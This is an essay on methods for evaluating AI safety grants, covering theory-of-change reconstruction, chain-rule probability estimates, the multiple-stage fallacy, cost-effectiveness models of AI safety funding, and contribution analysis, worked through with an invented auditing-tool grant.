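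The document contains very little about the later links. Shah and colleagues leave governance out, although they warn that if only one developer protects its models, criminals can switch to another developer's. An evaluator would need other sources to learn why competitors would adopt the same measures. A single theory would also be too coarse for a plan this broad. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group suggests reconstructing a large program's theory at several levels of abstraction, which here could mean one theory for the whole plan, one for amplified oversight and one for each experiment. Since the document is an espoused theory, the evaluator would also have to compare it with what the company funds, whom it hires and which projects it drops.

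### What the Shallow Review wrote down for others

The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety is an annual survey of alignment research, and many of its entries include a "Theory of Change" paragraph. Its entry *Inoculation prompting* (2025) covers instructing a model to misbehave mildly during training so that mild misbehavior does not grow into a general tendency to behave badly. Its entry *Inference-time* (2025) covers steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity or its choice of words as it runs, without retraining it. Both entries contain the same theory of change, word for word, even though the methods work at different times and in different ways.

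The shared paragraph lists background assumptions, such as that language models "don't seem very dangerous", that they acquire roughly human concepts, and that they do not develop hidden optimizers with their own goals. An evaluator can use these as candidate causal assumptions, but the paragraph contains no causal links because it includes no actors, steps or results. The reviewers may have written it for a wider family of methods that includes both methods.

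The one-line summary of inoculation prompting is more useful. An evaluator can use it to write the proposition that if researchers request the mild misbehavior during training, the model will be less inclined to misbehave in other ways afterwards. A possible warrant is that the model learns to treat the misbehavior as something it does only on request. This is a guess, but the entry names two researchers who could correct it, Alex Turner and Alex Cloud, and three papers to check it against. The summary of steering describes the technique but not its intended result, so the evaluator would have to start with the papers.

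Even the lists of papers need checking. A researcher whose group appears in a different entry reported that the three titles listed for its work matched no real papers or posts, although the links were correct. A listed critique had only a placeholder URL. He suspected a language model had made them up. The reviewers replied that they had written the review themselves and had disclosed how they used language models. They had also warned readers that they spent only about two hours on each entry and were not specialists in most of the subjects. The review is a good way to find out who works on what, but an evaluator should not treat its theories of change as the researchers' own.

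### How a reconstruction goes wrong

An evaluator can easily supply a tidier theory than the program had. Before their workshop, the evaluators of the obesity program interviewed its staff, read its documents and drew up a matrix of its aims and activities. The staff said that the evaluators had misrepresented the program. The evaluators realized that they had assumed the staff agreed when they did not, and had filled the gaps with their own expertise. The European Commission warns that policymakers also sometimes ask evaluators to "enrich" the thin assumptions behind a policy, which makes the policy look better founded than it is.

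The notes on where each answer came from are a partial safeguard, because a theory that the evaluator mostly inferred was probably not the program's. The evaluator should also leave gaps and contradictions in the diagram, and show the draft to the people whose statements it uses. Ehren and colleagues checked theirs with 14 people who had helped shape the inspection law or were responsible for carrying it out, and made only one change. This is reassuring, but people may also accept a flattering account of their own reasoning. Ehren and colleagues also caution that rewriting every statement in causal form can distort what lawmakers intended, since not all laws rest on causal reasoning.

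Staff may also rationalize afterwards. If university researchers adopt the auditing tool but no developer does, the group may sincerely remember that it was always meant for universities. The best check is a dated document from before the results, such as the proposal, an early email or the minutes of a planning meeting. The evaluator can also interview people separately, including someone who has left the project, and compare their accounts with spending and hiring records from that period. The European Commission describes a "designed blindness" in which evaluators, as well as staff, are so absorbed in a theory that they interpret everything in its terms and no longer test it. An outsider who writes a rival theory from the same documents can counteract this.

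A workshop that aims for consensus may merge rival theories. The researchers on the invented grant think that a good paper will attract auditors, while the funder thinks that auditors will come only if somebody adapts the tool to their needs. Both could agree to the sentence "the tool will be published and adopted", which hides their disagreement. The evaluator should write out both versions and find an observation on which they differ. If the paper comes out in month 14 and no auditor has asked for the tool by month 18, that counts against the researchers' version but not the funder's.

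Language models can extract causal claims from hundreds of documents at little cost, but they may invent claims or leave out the doubts expressed about real ones. Causal Map (2026), which makes software for this kind of work, reported a trial in which a language model looked for evidence on a theory with eight links in 19 household interviews. The coding cost $4.05. The model picked out 590 passages, and the software located all of them in the transcripts, 588 word for word. This check detects invented quotations, but it doesn't test whether the model interpreted the passages correctly.

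At a later step in the same trial, the software drew all eight links as though nobody had mentioned them, because it failed to recognize the names of the counts. The model had in fact found 572 supporting passages. Causal Map warns that a diagram can easily make a link without evidence look the same as a link that the evidence contradicts. If no document mentions whether auditors have a spare week, the evaluator doesn't yet know whether they do, and somebody needs to ask them.

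To catch smoothing, a person should compare a sample of the extracted claims with the original sentences and look for lost words such as "may", "if" and "we hope". The evaluator should also test whether the model would detect a wrong theory, which the trial did not do. For the invented grant, one could add a false link to the list, such as a promise by the researchers to train the auditors. If the model reports support for that promise, which the proposal never makes, the evaluator should read the documents without the model's help.

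## Estimating a long causal chain and choosing which link to test

Once an evaluator has written down each link and its conditions, she can estimate how likely the whole chain is to hold. By the *chain rule* of probability, she multiplies the links' probabilities together, estimating each one on the supposition that all the earlier links have held. For a chain of three links, A, B and C, the rule is:

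P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

A long causal chain can be unlikely to hold even when each link is likely to. If six independent links each have a 90 percent chance of holding, the whole chain has a 53 percent chance. At 80 percent per link, the chain's chance falls to 26 percent, and at 70 percent it falls to 12 percent.

Suppose the assessor of the invented grant assigns the six links probabilities of 0.8, 0.4, 0.5, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6. The product is 2.7 percent. For a $600,000 grant, that is about $22 million per expected success, where success means that a released model does less harm because of the grant.

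She then notices that she estimated links 3 and 4 for the tool as it is now, tried on only eight test models. The chain rule requires her to estimate them for a tool that already works on frontier models. An audit team would have a much better reason to adopt that tool, and the tool would be more likely to find faults that other methods miss.

| Link | First estimate | Estimate if the earlier links held |
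|---|---|---|
| 1. Works on test models | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2. Works on frontier models | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3. Audit team adopts it | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 4. Finds problems other methods miss | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 5. Developer acts on them | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 6. Released model does less harm | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Whole chain** | **2.7%** | **5.6%** |

The grant may also succeed by a route not in the table. The researchers have published their test models, and another group might use them to train auditors, whether or not the tool works. If this route is independent of the first and has a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that both fail is 0.944 × 0.95, or 89.6 percent. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 10.4 percent, and the cost per expected success drops to about $5.8 million. The assessor has nearly quadrupled her estimate without learning anything new about the tool.

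### The multiple-stage fallacy and its opposites

Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned against estimates like the assessor's first one. In the *multiple-stage fallacy*, someone lists many stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, multiplies them and gets a misleadingly small number. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* uses the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump at best a 50 percent chance at each, or about 2 percent overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump a 75 percent chance of winning the nomination.

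Silver knew that he needed conditional probabilities, but according to Arbital, these are hard to estimate because people who only imagine a surprising success revise their beliefs less than they would if they saw it happen. A candidate who has won for months is probably stronger than the forecaster thought. Silver's last stage, a fight at the party convention, was also unnecessary because Trump won enough delegates beforehand.

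People also tend to choose probabilities near the middle of the scale, so anyone can make an outcome look unlikely by dividing it into more stages. Suppose the assessor splits link 3 into four steps: the head of the audit team hears about the tool, gets permission to use it, finds someone to run it and keeps that person on the task. Giving each step 80 percent seems generous, but it lowers her estimate for the whole link from 70 percent to 41 percent. To match her original estimate, the four steps would have to average about 91 percent.

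Yudkowsky goes too far in concluding that the method is "doomed" and that nobody should use it. The chain rule is a theorem, so the errors are in the numbers people put into it, and one famous forecast is weak evidence that they can't choose better ones. Silver's low starting figure may even have been reasonable. An evaluator who gave up the chain would also lose her best way to find the weakest link. But she should compare the product with a direct estimate of the outcome. For example, if 2 of the last 20 auditing tools from research groups had affected a release decision, a product of 2.7 percent would need explaining.

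The opposite mistake is to forget that a chain is never more likely than its least likely link. Yudkowsky's *Burdensome Details* describes an experiment in which 68 percent of subjects thought Ronald Reagan was more likely to support unwed mothers and cut other spending than to support unwed mothers. The first can't be more likely, because every case of it is also a case of the second. Similarly, a grant proposal can seem more plausible because it describes exactly how a tool will reach an audit team, impress its head and delay a release, but each added detail is one more thing that can go wrong.

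*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that extra routes can mislead too. Ten independent routes with a 5 percent chance each give a 40 percent chance that at least one succeeds. If the right figure for each is 1 percent, the combined chance is below 10 percent. The assessor should therefore be able to name the people who would carry out a second route, just as she must for the first.

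### Effects that shrink along the chain

A link can also hold for some people and fail for others. In *Theory-based systematic reviews*, White (2018) uses the term *funnel of attrition* to explain why a program's effects are usually smaller toward the end of its causal chain. *Using the causal chain to make sense of the numbers*, from 3ie, which funds evaluations of aid programs, starts the funnel with 100 people a project is meant to help. Only some of them hear of it, fewer come, and fewer still understand what to do, agree with it and do it. Only some of those who do it benefit, though project plans often assume that all 100 people will.

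In Malawi and Zambia, social funds paid for projects that communities were supposed to choose at a meeting. Far more people knew about the fund in Malawi than in Zambia, but the same low percentage in both countries took an active part in the meeting. The evaluators found no effect on social capital, the trust and ties within a community, which was unsurprising given how few people took part. More publicity in Malawi would not have helped much, because people were dropping out at a later step.

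If the auditing tool were available for 100 audits at several developers, the teams might run it in 50 of them and find a new fault in 10. The developers might then act on 7 of these faults, and the repair might work in 4. This 4 percent success rate would give the funder four safer models, whereas a 4 percent chance that the whole chain holds would most likely give it none. The evaluator therefore has to estimate both the chance that the program works at all and the size of the effect if it does.

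An average at one step can hide a sharp difference between groups. In 12 Indian villages that managed their natural resources jointly, only about half of the people surveyed had voted for the village committee. Researchers were using statistical models to study who had been excluded, but according to 3ie, short descriptions of each village showed that only six had held elections and that nearly everyone in those six had voted. An adoption rate of 50 percent for the auditing tool could likewise mean that half of the developers allow outside software and half forbid it, in which case making the tool faster would not lead those who forbid it to adopt it.

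### Ranges instead of single numbers

A single probability also doesn't show how much the assessor could still learn. Suppose she put link 2 at 0.4 because she can't tell whether hidden objectives that arise by accident resemble planted ones. If they do, she would put the link at 0.7, and if they don't, at 0.1. The chance for the whole chain is either 9.9 or 1.4 percent. A funder that has to decide today and cares only about the average can use 5.6 percent. A funder that has six months left and renews grants only above 5 percent should try to find out which case holds.

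Ranges matter even more for quantities that vary by factors of ten or more. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (Sempere, 2026), an older work posted this July, estimates the cost of removing one *basis point*, or hundredth of a percentage point, of existential risk through technical AI safety research. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The median estimate is $26.7 million, but the mean is about $94 billion, because in a few simulated cases the research achieves almost nothing and the cost per basis point is enormous. Either figure alone would badly mislead a reader. Sempere also estimates the inverse, basis points per million dollars. Its mean is less than four times its median, so it is the better ratio to report.

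### The 2022 experiment and the GovAI estimate

In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (2022), Sempere asked six researchers to estimate the relative value of nine of the foundation's grants. They gave ranges that they were 90 percent sure contained the true value. In the first round they used an app to compare grants in pairs. In the second they compared each grant with a reference grant of the same type, and compared the reference grants with a year's work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

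In many cases one person's two ranges for the same grant did not overlap, as if someone had first answered 10 to 100 and then 500 to 1,000. The researchers later discussed the grants for an hour and gave new estimates, and this time different people's ranges mostly overlapped. But wide ranges overlap easily, and one researcher's range for the grant to GovAI, a group at Oxford that studied the governance of AI, was 0.1 to 1,000. The researchers may also have given in to social pressure. Sempere considered the agreement a weak sign of accuracy and suggested that a separate group repeat the exercise.

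The work took 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant. At that rate, he estimated, the equivalent of half to two full-time people could evaluate all the grants that effective altruist funders made in a year. For important decisions, he recommended spending more time and modeling each step of the path to impact, and he used GovAI as an example:

- a 12 percent chance that someone builds AGI before 2030
- a 30 percent chance that this happens in Britain, if it happens by then
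- a 90 percent chance that DeepMind builds it, if it happens in Britain
- a rise from 50 to 55 percent in the chance that it goes well, because of GovAI

Multiplying these numbers (12% × 30% × 90% × 5 percentage points) gives a reduction in existential risk of 0.162 percentage points. The printed answer is half that, 0.081 percent. Multiplying again by the starting chance of 50 percent would produce that figure, but the five-point rise already accounts for the starting chance.

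Sempere then replaced the single numbers with ranges: 1 to 30 percent for AGI before 2030, 10 to 50 percent for Britain, 80 to 100 percent for DeepMind and 0.1 to 10 points for GovAI's effect. In his notation, each range is the middle 90 percent of a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve with a long upper tail. The means are about 9, 25, 90 and 2.7 percent, which multiply to roughly 0.06 percent. His code cuts off values above 100 percent, which lowers the result to 0.052 percent. He reports 0.52 percent, ten times as high, so a decimal point may have been misplaced. Later in the essay, he gives the figure as 0.72 percent.

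He took the sixfold gap between his two printed results as normal for such rough estimates, but the version with ranges should have come out at about a third of the correct single figure. Someone who expects estimates to vary by a factor of ten can easily mistake an arithmetic error for ordinary uncertainty.

Multiplying his ranges together gives a median of about 0.01 percent and a 90 percent range of roughly 0.0006 to 0.2 percent, neither of which he printed. That range spans a factor of almost 400, while his widest input spans a factor of 100. Multiplying uncertain numbers makes the result more uncertain, but the range is still much narrower than it would be if all the low ends were multiplied together for the bottom and all the high ends for the top.

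Sempere's conclusion that GovAI was an outstanding opportunity holds despite these errors. He used another writer's view that removing a basis point of risk is worth $100 million to $1 billion. At 0.052 percent, GovAI's work would be worth $520 million to $5.2 billion, far more than the Open Philanthropy grant of about $430,000. But the chain includes only AGI that DeepMind builds in Britain before 2030, and his figure for the effect of GovAI's work is close to a guess. If a funder used this estimate to choose between two grants of similar value, a tenfold error would probably determine which one it chose. Readers could find the errors because Sempere published his inputs, which they couldn't have done if he had relied on intuition.

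### Newer models of AI safety funding

Public models of this kind are still rare. Trazzi (2025) asked for some in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, and people who replied gave several reasons for the shortage: donors disagree widely about the inputs, the field changes quickly, and publishing criticism is uncomfortable in a small community. Neel Nanda, an alignment researcher, suggested stating a worldview first and estimating a grant's effects only for people who share it.

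Some models cover only the early links in the chain. Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, measured viewing time per dollar, adjusted for the quality of the audience and the message. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* objected that viewing time is the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. A forecasting company has gone somewhat further by predicting whether outsiders will use a project's work at different levels of funding.

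In *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, Neyman estimated the effect of donations all the way to existential risk. Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on AI safety, announced a run for Congress in October 2025. Neyman gave him a 20 percent chance of winning and estimated that $85,000 in donations on the first day would raise that chance by one percentage point. He also estimated that a victory would reduce existential risk by 1 in 5,000, or two basis points. These figures imply a cost of about $4.25 million per basis point. Sempere recommends enthusiastically funding anything that costs less than about $5.4 million per basis point.

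The margin is too small to rely on. *Epistemic Spot Check*, by Michael Dickens, rebuilt the election part of the model with ranges in place of most of the single numbers. For donations after the first day, Dickens was 50 percent confident that an extra point of win probability cost between $36,000 and $380,000. If Neyman is right about the value of a victory, that is $1.8 million to $19 million per basis point, so the donation could fall on either side of the threshold. Dickens found that the cost of changing one vote was by far the most important input and thought that 5 to 10 hours of research could improve the estimate. He did not model the step from winning a seat to reducing risk, which is probably much harder to estimate.

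Bores lost the primary in June 2026 with 34 percent of the vote to the winner's 39.1 percent, according to Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is "the Fight of Our Time"*. The loss is little evidence for or against the model, since a candidate with a 20 percent chance usually loses. The campaign illustrates how links can interact. Political committees with ties to technology and AI companies spent an estimated $27 million on the race, much of it against Bores. Neyman had subtracted 10 percent for the possibility that donations to Bores would provoke more spending by his opponents, and Dickens thought this was too little. The result can't settle that disagreement, because nobody knows what the committees would have spent if Bores had raised less.

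The inputs to an estimate can also be wrong. In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, Hazem (2026) calculated that a new researcher does as much good as someone who donates about $5 million a year to effective health charities. He used a 0.75 percent chance of AI catastrophe, which he attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety. Some weeks later, a Samotsvety member pointed out that the group's published figure was 25 percent, 33 times as high. Hazem thought he had probably failed to check a number from the AI model that helped him find sources. The error did not undermine his argument because he had wanted a cautious lower estimate, but an overestimate would have.

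Dickens also commented that the model didn't account for safety research that does harm, for example by making AI easier to sell and so speeding up its development. A product of probabilities can't be negative, so the evaluator has to write harmful effects as a separate chain and subtract them. For the auditing tool, that chain might begin with the tool missing a model's hidden objective, which gives the developer the confidence to release the model.

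### Which link to test first

An evaluator can seldom afford to test every link, so she should give priority to those that are uncertain, could change a decision and are cheap to test.

Late links usually need larger samples to test by experiment because fewer participants reach each successive stage. The World Bank's *Statistical Power and the Funnel of Attribution* illustrates this with made-up numbers for a program that trains companies to attract investors. Of 1,000 untrained companies, 250 want outside investment, 150 try to pitch to investors, 50 get to pitch and 10 receive money. If training doubled the number at every stage, researchers would need 85 companies in each group to have a 90 percent chance of detecting the effect at the first stage, and 3,300 at the last. The real study had only 346 companies, and the researchers had to work in five countries to find them. They could instead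 test the first stage and use existing data on the later stages to estimate the final effect.

For the invented grant, suppose that a renewal at month 18 would cost another $600,000 and that the funder will renew if the main chain has at least a 5 percent chance. The second route doesn't affect this decision, since the test models are already public. At 5.6 percent, the funder would renew, but it would keep its money if a test showed that a link had failed. If the test is always right, its expected saving is therefore the chance of failure times $600,000, minus the cost of the test.

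| Link | Chance of failure if the earlier links hold | Test | Cost | Expected saving after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | Try the tool on a frontier model | $40,000 | $320,000 |
| 3 | 30% | Ask audit teams what would stop them, and time a trial run | $3,000 | $177,000 |
| 1 | 20% | Have an outsider plant objectives in ten new models | $10,000 | $110,000 |
| 4 | 40% | Compare audits with and without the tool over ten months | $80,000 | None by month 18 |
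| 5 | 30% | Follow what developers do with the findings | Unknown | None by month 18 |
| 6 | 40% | Follow the models after release | Unknown | None by month 18 |

Although link 2 is the most valuable to test, the evaluator should first talk to the audit teams, which she can do within days. She should then run the blind test of link 1, because if the tool fails on test models, the $40,000 trial on a frontier model is unnecessary. The three tests together cost at most $53,000 and have a 78 percent chance of finding a failure. If all three links hold, the rest of the chain has a 25 percent chance of holding, and the funder can renew with much more confidence.

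Real tests are less conclusive, and process tracing is one way to judge how far a result should change an estimate. The researchers can also fix some failures, such as a tool that is too slow, so investigating link 3 is probably worth more than the table indicates.

The ranking of the links is more reliable than the 5.6 percent estimate. Link 2 would stay at the top unless its chance of failure were below about 36 percent. The assessor can be fairly sure the chance is higher than that without knowing whether it is 50 or 70 percent.

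## Contribution analysis: building and challenging a causal account

In contribution analysis, the evaluator starts from a change that has already happened and writes an account of how the program helped to cause it. She then looks for the weakest part of that account and gathers more evidence on it.

Suppose the hypothetical grant for an auditing tool ends at month 24, and two months later a large AI developer starts requiring audits for hidden objectives before every release. The researchers credit their tool, but the developer's engineers had been building their own, a regulator had been pressing developers to test for hidden objectives, and another foundation had wanted to fund the same research.

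### Mayne's six steps

John Mayne divided contribution analysis into six steps. BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis*, an online guide, presents them as a loop because the evaluator often has to return to earlier steps.

1. **Set out the causal question.** The evaluator asks whether it is reasonable to conclude that the grant contributed to the developer's decision, not whether the grant alone caused it. She agrees with the funder on how confident the answer must be. If a grant of this size could hardly have mattered, she may stop here.
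2. **Develop the theory of change and its risks.** For each link, she writes down what must hold and what could prevent it. She also separates what the researchers controlled (the tool) from what they could influence directly (the audit team's trial) and indirectly (the developer's policy).
3. **Gather existing evidence.** She looks for records of the activities and results, of the assumptions, and of other influences. Here these include progress reports, the developer's safety reports and the regulator's announcements.
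4. **Assemble the contribution story and criticize it.** She asks which links have good evidence, which have little, and who disagrees with the story.
5. **Seek more evidence.** She collects new data where the story is weakest, for example through interviews, surveys or case studies.
6. **Revise the story.** If it is still weak, she returns to step 4, or to step 2 if the theory itself was wrong.

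The first story for the invented grant might go like this. The researchers published the tool in month 14. The head of the developer's audit team saw a demonstration in month 16, and in month 20 her team ran the tool on an unreleased model. It finished within the week available and found a fault that the team's other methods had missed. In month 26 the developer made such audits compulsory.

The weakest step is from the trial to the new policy. The only evidence that the trial led to the policy is that the trial came first, and the regulator published draft rules on hidden objectives between the two, in month 22. The policy also doesn't specify which tool the auditors must use.

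### What a contribution claim requires

TASO's *Contribution Analysis*, a guide for evaluators of British higher education programs, lists four conditions, based on Mayne's work, for a contribution claim. The program must have a reasoned theory of change, and its staff must have carried out the planned activities. Evidence must confirm that the expected results followed and that the assumptions behind them held. Finally, the evaluator must show either that other influences made no significant difference or how they contributed.

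The first story meets most of these conditions. The researchers built and demonstrated the tool, the audit team tried it, and it ran within a week, as the theory assumed. The story does not yet account for the regulator, the in-house tool or the other foundation.

Mayne later explained what it means for one cause among several to have "contributed". He used the idea of a *causal package*, a set of conditions that together are enough to produce the result. MandE NEWS's *Making causal claims* summarizes his view that the program alone is neither necessary nor sufficient for the result, but is a necessary part of a sufficient package. Mayne took this idea from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who called such a cause an *INUS condition*. The letters stand for insufficient, necessary, unnecessary and sufficient. The cause is insufficient by itself but necessary to its package, while the package is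 unnecessary, because a different one could also produce the result, but sufficient when it is complete.

For the invented grant, there might be two such packages:

- the grant's tool + the draft rules + a free week in the audit schedule
- the in-house tool + the draft rules + a delay to the next release

Either package would lead the developer to make audits compulsory. The grant's tool is a necessary part of the first package, since the draft rules and a free week would achieve nothing without a working tool. But the tool is not necessary for the result, because the second package could also have produced it.

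A program can therefore contribute to something that would have happened anyway. If the developer relied on the grant's tool, the grant contributed, even if the in-house tool would have been ready a month later. A funder deciding what to support next needs to know both that the grant contributed and what would have happened without it, but a contribution claim covers only the contribution.

The three supposed rivals also affect the claim differently. The regulator's pressure belongs to the same causal package as the grant, so the two don't compete. The in-house tool does compete, because the grant's tool may have contributed nothing if the audit team relied on the in-house one. The other foundation never paid, so it can't explain the new policy. It matters only when asking what would have happened without this funder.

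### Grading the rivals

Lemire (2010), in *Contribution Analysis*, found Mayne's method good at identifying outside influences but weak at determining how much each one mattered. Lemire, Nielsen and Dybdal (2012), in *Making contribution analysis work*, proposed a framework for both tasks, the *Relevant Explanation Finder*. The evaluator lists factors that may have helped or hindered the program, and explanations of the result that don't involve it, then assesses the influence of each. Evaluators of a primary school health program found that the framework helped them focus their analysis, but they suggested simplifying its criteria.

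In a simple version for the invented grant, the evaluator would ask how strong the evidence is that each factor was at work and how much of the result it explains. Before she looks, she should write down what evidence each factor would have left. She should put the grant's own tool through the same kind of test as its rivals.

| Factor | Evidence it should have left | What the evaluator finds | Judgment |
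|---|---|---|---|
| The grant's tool | Minutes in which managers discuss the trial | The head of the audit team cited it to show that an audit fits into a week | Important; strong evidence |
| In-house tool | Records of its use in audits before month 26 | It took three weeks per model, and no audit had used it | Minor; strong evidence |
| Regulator's pressure | Minutes in which managers discuss the draft rules | Managers gave the rules as their reason for making audits compulsory | Important; strong evidence |
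| Another foundation | A dated decision on the researchers' proposal | It had approved $500,000, to start six months later | Would probably have replaced the grant; fairly strong evidence |

In the revised story, the draft rules gave the developer a reason to make audits compulsory, and the grant's tool showed that the developer could do so without delaying releases. Without this funder, another foundation would probably have paid for similar work, starting six months later. The funder can claim that its grant contributed to the policy, but its money may have brought the policy forward by only about six months. The other foundation presumably spent its $500,000 on something else, and the value of that project is part of what the funder's decision achieved.

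The evaluator should also check whether the second foundation approved the auditing tool independently of the first funder. Delahais's *Contribution analysis* describes an evaluation of a foundation that supports life sciences research. One of that foundation's eight contributions was to make a project more credible, which could attract money from others. If the second foundation approved the auditing tool because the first funder already had, it would not have funded the tool in the first funder's place.

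The table doesn't show whether the regulator or the grant mattered more. Mayne, in *Assessing the relative importance of causal factors*, doubts that such questions have a numerical answer. He suggests first defining "importance", for example as perceived influence, the role each factor played or the money spent. Here the regulator supplied the motive and the grant the means. Describing those roles is more useful to the funder than an unverifiable claim that the grant deserves 40 percent of the credit.

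### What 36 awards can show about a fund

The Global Challenges Research Fund shows how hard these conditions are to meet across a large portfolio. Its evaluators spent years preparing before they judged its results. *Evaluation of the Global Challenges Research Fund* (Leavy, Vogel and Hepworth, 2024) used contribution analysis to find out whether anyone had used the fund's research. The fund had made more than 3,000 awards in over 40 countries, too varied for a representative sample, so the evaluators chose five clusters, each on one theme in one country or region. They sampled 45 awards and were able to analyze 36: nine each in India and the southern Indian Ocean, and six each in Kenya, Lebanon and Vietnam.

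Leavy and colleagues concluded that the awards were progressing faster than the fund's theory of change had predicted. Under the theory, long-term outcomes would appear after 10 to 12 years, but the evaluators found early examples within nine. In Kenya, for instance, regulators adopted a researcher-made map as a tool for licensing fish farms on Lake Victoria. In South Africa, research helped small-scale fishing communities get their customary rights included in the maps for a national marine plan. Almost all the awards gave researchers new skills or better career prospects.

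The nine missing awards make it harder to say how common such successes were. Some grant holders did not respond, mainly because their awards had ended. The evaluators found replacements where they could, so the number that dropped out may be higher than nine. The last column below shows the possible share of all 45 awards that achieved the outcome, from the lowest (none of the missing nine did) to the highest (all nine did).

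| Long-term outcome | Awards with evidence | Share of the 36 analyzed | Possible share of all 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better policy | 11 | 31% | 24–44% |
| Better practice | 15 | 42% | 33–53% |
| Stronger markets | 3 | 8% | 7–27% |

The true figures are probably in the lower part of each range, since a team whose project produced nothing has less reason to answer an evaluator's email, though some successful researchers may not have replied because they had moved on to other work. The ranges can't be extended to the other 3,000 or so awards, because the evaluators chose the sample by looking for themes with enough projects to study and considering the ministry's priorities for its next fund.

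Missing awards don't weaken the claim about the Lake Victoria map, because that claim doesn't depend on how other projects turned out. Missing interviews are a more serious problem. Some grant holders would not share contact details for their local partners, and some team members declined to be interviewed. Although the evaluators sought additional interviews and obtained some contacts through other people they met, the gaps still matter because a local partner is often the person best placed to say that a policy was already on its way before the research arrived.

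Leavy and colleagues graded their confidence in each finding by how well the evidence covered the outcome, fitted together and agreed across sources. These are sensible criteria, but accounts from a grant holder, a grateful partner and a final report can agree and still omit the same rival explanation. The synthesis has no section on rival explanations, though the evaluators may have tested some in the individual case studies. They also credit the fund with better policy in all five clusters, but the count beside that claim covers 11 awards in four clusters.

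The South African example needs such a test more than the Lake Victoria one. The Lake Victoria map was the researchers' own product, so its use by regulators is direct evidence of a contribution. In South Africa, researchers and activists had been working on fishing rights for many years, and their campaign might have succeeded without the fund. Leavy and colleagues report that evidence from a program the fund supported formed the basis of successful legal challenges. An evaluator could check which evidence the courts relied on, and could compare drafts of the marine plan from before and after the research reached the planners.

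The synthesis also tends to attribute success to the fund's flexible money and the researchers' way of working, and failure to politics, conflict and budget cuts. This may be true, especially in Lebanon, where the economy had collapsed. But grant holders who took credit for success and blamed circumstances for failure would produce the same pattern. The evaluators reported some failures by the researchers themselves. One team tried to introduce tracking devices for small boats but had not consulted fishers enough to learn that they feared surveillance by the authorities.

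### How often evaluators test rival explanations

The published reviews suggest that evaluators often don't test rival explanations thoroughly, although nobody seems to have measured how often. *Contribution Analysis Applied* (Dybdal, Nielsen and Lemire, 2010) found that few studies had used contribution analysis in practice, despite the attention it had received. The literature has grown since then. *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* (Nielsen and Lemire, 2026) analyzed 53 publications, 20 of them by Mayne, but did not count how many tested rival explanations. It also left out field-specific journals, such as those in public health, and most unpublished reports, so actual practice could be better or worse than the review suggests.

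One reason for thin testing is cost. Nielsen and Lemire report that Thomas Delahais and Jacques Toulemonde, after five years of using the method, warned that they could not promise a rigorous analysis of "more than a few causal issues". Other evaluators have merged steps or narrowed their questions to save money. Some may never have intended to follow the method closely. Delahais has noticed people using "contribution analysis" as a flattering name for any theory-based evaluation, and he lists careful testing of alternative explanations among the features that distinguish the actual method.

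Nielsen and Lemire propose quality standards that would require evaluators to test alternative explanations systematically and openly. Until such standards exist, a funder that commissions a contribution analysis should require these tests in the contract and limit the study to one or two links. For the hypothetical grant, thoroughly testing why the developer changed its policy would be more useful than briefly examining all six links.

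### Confirmation bias and its remedies

Critics fear that contribution analysis invites *confirmation bias*, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. The evaluator begins with a theory in which the program works, then talks mostly to people who took part in it. She may also revise the theory as she goes. In *What does quality contribution analysis look like in practice*, the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group describes moving back and forth between evidence, theory and alternative explanations until the theory of change has become an "explanation of change". An evaluator can learn a lot this way, but she can also adjust the theory until nothing she has found contradicts it.

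To reduce the risk, Delahais and the World Bank's evaluators advise starting from the change instead of the program. For example, the evaluator interviewing the developer's managers would first ask why they made audits compulsory, and only later mention the tool. If they talk for half an hour about the regulator and never bring up the trial, that counts against the first story. Managers who know who commissioned the interview may still say what they think the funder wants to hear, so the minutes of their meetings are better evidence.

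Delahais also recommends applying the same kinds of test to the program and to rival explanations. He admits that this can become cumbersome and that badly designed tests may hardly change anyone's confidence. Evaluators can use process tracing to judge in advance how much a piece of evidence would count for or against each explanation.

Delahais and Toulemonde use a table in which each row records one piece of evidence about one link in the causal chain, with its source, its strength, and whether it confirms or refutes the claim. If every row is marked as confirming, either the causal account is unusually well supported or the evaluator didn't look for evidence against it.

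Mayne gave rival explanations less weight than these proposals do. In his 2019 article, he argued that outside factors play only a limited role in establishing a contribution claim, that a robust theory of change guards against bias, and that stakeholders' opinions about the contribution are not central. The causal package supports part of this argument, since proving that the regulator mattered doesn't prove that the grant didn't. But every step in the first story about the auditing tool could be true even if managers had never heard of the trial. The evaluator can rule that out only by investigating why they acted, and she will probably learn about the rival explanations in the process.

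Outside reviewers can look for explanations that the evaluator missed. Delahais and Toulemonde studied whether two forestry research centers had contributed to sustainable logging in six countries of the Congo Basin. They interviewed 65 people, reviewed 130 documents and carried out three case studies. They concluded that the centers had the most influence through national management standards and the criteria for certifying timber companies. According to BetterEvaluation, a steering group then reviewed all the working documents, several researchers read the first case study and the final report, and another reviewer examined the evidence behind the main findings and identified questionable points.

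Reviewers with a stake in the program may challenge only the findings they dislike. TASO describes an evaluation by Delahais and Toulemonde of two European Commission programs meant to encourage citizens to debate European issues. The evaluators did 21 case studies and tried to balance confirming and disconfirming evidence. Their draft was quite negative, and the programs' managers challenged it so strongly that the evaluators had to find more evidence for several findings or reword them. They kept their main conclusion that the programs had not started any debate beyond their own small audience.

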